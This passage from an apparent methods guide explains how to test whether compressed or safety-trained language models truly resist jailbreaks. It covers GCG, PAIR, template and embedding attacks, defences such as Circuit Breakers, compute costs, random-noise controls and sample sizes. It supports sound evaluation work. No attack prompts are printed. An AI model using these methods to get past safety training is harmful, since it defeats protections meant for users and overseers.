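A defence that makes attacks 13 times as expensive could be worthwhile even if it eventually fails, but tests with very large budgets don't account for this benefit. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that real attackers weigh the cost of an attack against what they gain, so a defender can succeed by making attacks cost more than they are worth.

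Nasr and colleagues defend their large budgets as standard practice in security research. They wanted to learn whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that some systems are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, but they don't think a defence counts as secure in this sense if a GPU cluster can defeat it in a day.

Many of their attacks also took few resources. On Gemini, successful searches against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching needed a median of 14 queries, so the objection that attacks take too many resources is weak for these defences. It matters more for Circuit Breakers, where the attack that always succeeded required training a language model as the attacker.

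Ehghaghi and colleagues propose a measure that counts the attacker's computation. Let $R(k)$ be the share of requests on which an attack has succeeded within $k$ attempts, and $C(k)$ the average number of arithmetic operations it has used per request by then. The compute needed to reach 50% risk is

$$C_{50}=\min_k\{\,C(k): R(k)\ge 0.5\,\}.$$

$C_{50}$ is infinite if an attack never reaches a 50% success rate across the requests. Running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations, so GCG's gradients, PAIR's rewriting model and a simple template can all be measured in the same unit. The team reports compute in TFLOPs, or trillions of operations.

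Measuring the compute an attack needs shows a difference between Qwen3-4B and SafeRL that their success rates barely reflect. An attack that tries a different template each time succeeded within ten attempts on 86% of requests to Qwen3-4B and 83% of requests to SafeRL. Reaching 50% success took 21.2 TFLOPs on Qwen3-4B and 24.5 on SafeRL, a 16% increase, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. A second benchmark showed a similar increase, from 24.2 to 29.4 TFLOPs, with success rates of 83% and 84%.

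The difference seems real but is too small to deter anyone. Running the template attack on 200 requests took between half an hour and an hour on one graphics processor, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. That time includes scoring every attempt with an 8-billion-parameter judge, which is twice the size of the model under attack. An attacker could skip the judge by reading the answers.

Not every difference in compute that the team reports is reliable. On the second benchmark, GCG succeeded equally often (58%) on two training stages of the Tulu 3 model, but reaching 50% risk took 11 TFLOPs more on the later one. This difference is smaller than the margins of error on the two figures (24 and 20 TFLOPs), but the team calls it a notable barrier.

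$C_{50}$, like the success rate, depends on the attack. For GCG it was infinite on Qwen3-4B and 189 TFLOPs on SafeRL, so by this measure the safety training made the model easier to attack. PAIR reached 50% success on Qwen3-4B with only 31.3 TFLOPs, which shows that the infinite value was specific to ten steps of GCG. A measured $C_{50}$ is at best an upper limit on the compute the most efficient attack would need, and Ehghaghi and colleagues did not include attacks adapted to each model.

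Quantized models would need a further adjustment. Rounding weights to four bits leaves the number of operations about the same but can reduce the time and money each one takes. If a 16-bit model and its 4-bit version had the same $C_{50}$, an attacker could still break the 4-bit version with less time and money.

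## How to test a claim that a modification adds resistance

Before calling a modified model more resistant, a tester has to rule out other reasons an attack might succeed less often. The steps below address these reasons one at a time. Much of the sequence adapts the 2019 guide for image classifiers.

1. State the threat model and use it for both models. Otherwise a different message format or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) could explain the result.
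2. Attack the modified model directly, with the budget used on the original. This rules out poor transfer.
3. Add steps and restarts until success levels off on both models. This rules out a search that stopped too early.
4. Confirm that the gradients are usable, which rules out masking and software faults.
5. Run at least one attack that needs no gradients, in case the fourth step missed something.
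6. Score the answers with a judge that people have checked on both models. This rules out scoring error.
7. Measure competence separately, along with refusals of harmless requests. This rules out a model that is merely damaged or refuses more of everything.

The first step matters because small differences in setup can outweigh the effect of compression. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B in several reasonable configurations. The attack succeeded on 77% of requests at 16 bits and 71% at 8 bits. Changing only the chat template (the fixed formatting around each message) raised the 16-bit figure to 85%, and leaving out the system prompt lowered it to 47%. The paper reports a 14-point drop for the 8-bit model, but that is measured from the 85% result, so it combines the effects of the template and the rounding.

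Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) say in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that a threat model for text should also fix which part of the input the attacker controls, how many tokens the attacker may change and what counts as success. One defence they describe checked every stretch of a prompt for harmful instructions and came with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee assumed that the attacker would keep the original request, and the team got past the defence by making the request vaguer.

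For the direct attack, an equal budget can still be unfair if the tester chose the attack's settings on the original model. The tester should tune the settings on each model, then extend both searches until doubling the steps adds less than, say, two points to the success rate. Beyer and colleagues also tried the prompt from every step of GCG, which can find successes that the last prompt misses. Success can also level off because of an implementation error, which more steps would not reveal. In the same study, mishandling one invisible space token cut GCG's success against Llama 2 by 28%.

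To check GCG's gradients, the tester can compare 100 token swaps chosen using the gradient with 100 random ones. If the chosen swaps lower the loss no more than the random ones, the gradient isn't helping. For models that round only their weights, the tester can get exact gradients from the 16-bit copy that Agnihotri and colleagues used.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges did no better on average than a coin flip under the conditions of adversarial testing, so a judge needs to be checked on the actual answers being tested. Kaya saved time by focusing on labelling pairs of answers that the judge had scored differently for the two models. For Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya labelled all 101 of these pairs, but only 25 of the 393 pairs where the judge scored neither answer as harmful. Each label in the second group stood for about 16 pairs, so changing one could move the estimated difference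 by almost three points. A team with time for more labels would therefore use it best on pairs from the second group.

Competence tests should include harmless tasks placed in the same jailbreak templates. The probability a model assigns to ordinary text is useful mainly for catching broken copies. Kaya discarded a GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-3B because it made each token of the original's harmless answers about 11,000 times less probable on average. But when Kaya added only half of the 4-bit rounding error to Llama 3.2 3B, compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points even though these probabilities hardly changed.

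### An attack that should always succeed

One way to test the attack itself is to make it unrealistically powerful. The embedding attack used against Circuit Breakers does this by adjusting a model's internal word vectors, or embeddings, much as PGD adjusts pixels:

$$e_{t+1}=e_t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{e}\,\mathcal{L}(e_t,y)\big)$$

Here $e_t$ is the set of embeddings added to the request at step $t$, $y$ is the compliant opening the attacker wants, $\mathcal{L}$ is low when that opening is probable, and $\alpha$ is the step size. With no limit on the size of the changes, the resulting embeddings usually don't match any words.

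Schwinn and colleagues (2023) made Llama 2 begin a compliant answer to every request they tried, with fewer than nine passes through the model on average. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) succeeded on practically every request to four open models. On Llama 2, the first embeddings to produce the compliant opening worked for only 68.5% of requests, but trying the embeddings repeatedly during the search raised that to 100%.

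Such an attack should succeed on both the original and the modified model. If it fails on the modified model, testers should first suspect the attack, as Schwinn and Geisler showed for Circuit Breakers. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) reports results for several attack settings. One setting succeeded on 20% of requests to a defence called RepBend and 2% of requests to Circuit Breakers. Another succeeded on 2% of requests to RepBend and 12% to Circuit Breakers. The ranking of the two defences therefore depends on which of these settings is used, and a tester who tried only one would not have discovered this.

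If no setting works, the tester can aim the attack at a harmless sentence that the model would not otherwise write. If that also fails, it suggests bad gradients or faulty software. If the attack easily produces the sentence, the model may have lost the ability to write harmful answers, as did the models that Orgad and colleagues pruned.

Success on both models shows that the gradients can guide small steps. If people read the answers, it can also show that the modified model can still be harmful. It doesn't show that there is a sequence of words that would have the same effect, so the two models could still differ greatly in their resistance to text. It also doesn't prove that GCG's gradients are adequate, because swapping a token is a large jump and the gradient describes only small steps.

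### A random change of the same size

Prompts tuned on the original may fail on the modified model simply because the weights are different. A control modification tests this. If the modification changed the weights $W$ by $E$, the tester builds a control with weights

$$W_{\text{control}}=W+N,\qquad \|N\|=\|E\|,$$

where $N$ is random noise, matched in size to $E$ within each layer or each row of weights. Noise has no particular reason to strengthen refusal. If the old prompts fail as often on the control as on the modified model, their failure is no evidence that the modification did anything special.

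When comparing pruning with random deletion, the tester should match the size of the change rather than the share of weights removed. Deleting a random 20% of the weights removes many large ones, so it changes the model more than deleting the smallest 20%.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, came close to running this control. They added random noise to Llama 2 and Vicuna and retried published jailbreak prompts that GCG and PAIR had produced for those models. Small amounts of noise sharply reduced the prompts' success. The evidence for Llama 2 is thin because only six prompts were available, and only four of them worked before the change. Peng and colleagues note that attackers could optimize prompts on the noisy models, but they did not test this.

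They also did not match the noise to a compression method. Kaya did, for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, but used prompts that had not been tuned on the original model. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) used matched noise and shuffled rounding errors to study a preference a model had learned in training, and *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) used matched noise to study wrong answers. Combining a size-matched control with prompts tuned on the original, and then searching for new prompts on the control, remains a proposal.

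The test needs more than one control because results vary between controls. Kaya's six random versions of Llama changed compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. The real 4-bit model's compliance fell by 10.3 points, more than in any of the six, but a seventh random version would also have a one-in-seven chance of ranking lowest. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 19 controls. Kaya's stronger evidence came from reversing and rescaling the 4-bit model's actual error.

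An 8-bit copy is a useful second control, since it changes the model very little. On Kaya's three models, it changed the judge's verdict on 3% to 10% of requests while the overall rate stayed about the same. So if the modified model refuses a few requests that the original model answers, that does not show that the modification added resistance. When Wang and colleagues searched for prompts that separated 16-bit from 8-bit integer versions, they found one for at least 98% of requests on each of four models.

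### Reading a two-by-two table

Suppose a tester optimizes a prompt for each request on the original model, does the same on the modified model, and then tries both sets of prompts on both models. The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented numbers.

| Success (%), invented | Case A: on original | Case A: on modified | Case B: on original | Case B: on modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts made on original | 60 | 25 | 60 | 25 |
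| Prompts made on modified | 30 | 57 | 52 | 28 |

A study that used only the original's prompts would report the same fall in both cases, from 60% to 25%.

Case A is transfer failure. Prompts made for either model work well on that model and badly on the other. Under direct attack the models differ by three points, so nearly all of the apparent resistance disappears.

Case B looks like real resistance. The direct search succeeds on only 28% of requests to the modified model, but the same prompts succeed on 52% of requests to the original. The search can evidently find effective jailbreaks, and the modified model resists many that work on the original. If those prompts had succeeded on only 10% of requests to the original and 12% to the modified model, the search itself would be suspect, especially since the transferred prompts did better.

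The 28% in case B may understate the modified model's vulnerability, because the two sets of prompts could succeed on different requests. If they never succeeded on the same request, an attacker with both sets would succeed on 53% of requests. The tester should count a request as broken if either prompt works, for both the modified and original models. The tester should also generate new answers for all four cells, to discount lucky successes.

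Case B still needs the checks on competence and judging, because a model that can no longer write a useful answer would produce the same pattern.

### How many requests

Suppose the true success rate falls from $p_1=40\%$ to $p_2=30\%$. If each model receives its own random set of $n$ requests, the usual formula is

$$n=\frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2},\qquad \bar p=\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}.$$

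At a 5% significance level (z = 1.96), an 80% chance (z = 0.84) of detecting a fall in attack success rate from 40% to 30% takes about 356 requests per model. A fall from 40% to 35% takes about 1,470. With 50 requests per model, a common number in this literature, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% only if the rate drops to about 15% or lower.

Giving both models the same requests can reduce the number needed, because some requests are easy for the attack on either model and others are hard on both. What matters then is $\psi$, the share of requests on which the outcomes differ. With $d=p_1-p_2$, the number of requests is approximately

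$$n=\frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-d^2}\big)^2}{d^2}.$$

| Requests with different outcomes | Requests needed for a fall from 40% to 30% |
|---|---|
| 46% (outcomes unrelated) | 359 |
| 30% | 234 |
| 20% | 155 |
| 17% | about 130 |

The last row is close to Kaya's jailbreak test, in which 67 of 400 outcomes (about 17%) differed between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama. That test used fixed prompts and no random sampling. Running a new attack search on each model adds randomness, so a tester should plan for a larger share of differing outcomes, perhaps 30%. If the two models' outcomes are unrelated, pairing does not reduce the sample size needed.

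A statistically insignificant difference doesn't show that two models are equally resistant. Kaya called two models equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lay within five points of zero.

The requests used to find an effect also shouldn't be used to measure it. On Kaya's first 200 jailbreak prompts, 4-bit rounding lowered Llama's compliance by 14.5 points and raised Qwen3-4B's by 10. On 400 new prompts, the changes were 10.3 and 3.8 points. Beyer and colleagues recommend a small fixed set of requests for development and the full benchmark for the main claim.

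### Seeds and calibration text

Search attacks make random choices, so a second run with another random seed can give a different success rate. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, ran four attacks with five seeds each. In most configurations, the success rate varied by up to 20 percentage points between seeds, and in one it varied by 50. They tested only ten prompts, so a single changed outcome moved the rate by ten points. They advise averaging over at least three seeds. It is also worth setting the judge's randomness to zero, which they found made its verdicts repeatable, though those verdicts can still be wrong.

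Extra seeds do not replace extra requests. Three runs on the same 119 requests give 357 results, but these carry less information than results from 357 different requests.

Tests that share one suffix across requests need far more runs. Yang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 27.6 points between GCG runs on Llama 3, so detecting a ten-point fall would take about 120 runs per model. Optimizing a separate prompt for each request avoids most of this problem.

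The modification can also vary from run to run. AWQ, GPTQ and WANDA calibrate on a sample of text, and a different sample produces a different model. In Chhabra and Khalili's pruning tests, the choice of text affected safety. Testing one modified model is enough for a claim about that model, but a claim about the method needs several, made with different calibration samples and preferably from several original models. The tester should treat each modified model as one observation.

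### Cost and small teams

A full test takes a lot of compute. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG, with its default settings, makes 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes for a single request. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) combined six attacks that together tried 727 prompts per request, which took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on an H100, a data-centre processor. At that rate, testing two models on 356 requests would take about 340 hours, and a paired test with 155 requests about 150 hours, not counting repeated seeds or controls. Comparing the models at equal compute as well as equal steps adds little to this time.

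The same study looked for faster substitutes. An embedding attack took about five seconds per request, and sending the plain request took about one. Across models from six families, success on plain requests ranked the models almost as the six attacks did (a rank correlation of 0.94). Plain requests are therefore useful for choosing which of many compressed versions to test properly, but they are poor evidence about a single compressed model, because the families differed far more than a model usually differs from its own 8-bit or 4-bit copy. The study also ran all the models at 16 bits, so it did not test the ranking on such copies.

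Tests with fixed prompts need little computing power. Kaya's study, including three models, dozens of modified versions and the random controls, took about 108 hours on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory. A small team can run similar tests and report that a particular set of prompts works less often on a particular model. With random controls, it can also report whether random changes of the same size have a similar effect.

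A small team can also refute a claim. Suppose a paper reports that attacks succeed on 25% of requests to a pruned model. The team picks 20 of those requests at random, attacks the model directly and succeeds on 10. It would get 10 or more successes only about 1.4% of the time if the true rate were 25%. Even with all six attacks, this test would take about ten hours on one H100. Confirming the original claim would take hundreds of requests, and finding nothing against it in 20 attempts would be only weak evidence that it is true.

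If the team can run direct attacks on only 50 requests, it should choose one attack that uses gradients and one that doesn't, run both until their success rates level off, and publish the prompts and answers so that others can add to them. With 50 requests, it can claim a large gain in resistance if it finds one, but it can't rule out a small gain or loss.

### What each result supports

The claims in this table get stronger from top to bottom, except in rows two to five, which describe results that block a stronger claim. Even the claim in the last row applies only to the attacks and budget the tester used.

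| Result | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Fixed or transferred prompts succeed less often, and nobody has attacked the modified model directly | This prompt set fails more often on this model |
| The same prompts fail as often on several random controls | Changes of this size break these prompts |
| A direct attack brings success back to the original's level | The old prompts transfer poorly, with no sign of added resistance |
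| The gradient attack fails, but a transferred or gradient-free attack does clearly better | This gradient attack works poorly on this model |
| All attacks succeed less often, but the model also writes worse or refuses more harmless requests | The model gives less harmful help, possibly because it gives less help of any kind |
| All direct attacks level off at a lower rate, gradients and judge pass their checks, and competence and harmless refusals are unchanged | This model is harder to jailbreak within this budget |
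| The previous result holds across several original models, seeds and calibration samples | This method makes models of this kind harder to jailbreak within this budget |
| The gain also survives outsiders who design attacks around the modification | The method adds resistance against informed attackers within the budgets they tried |
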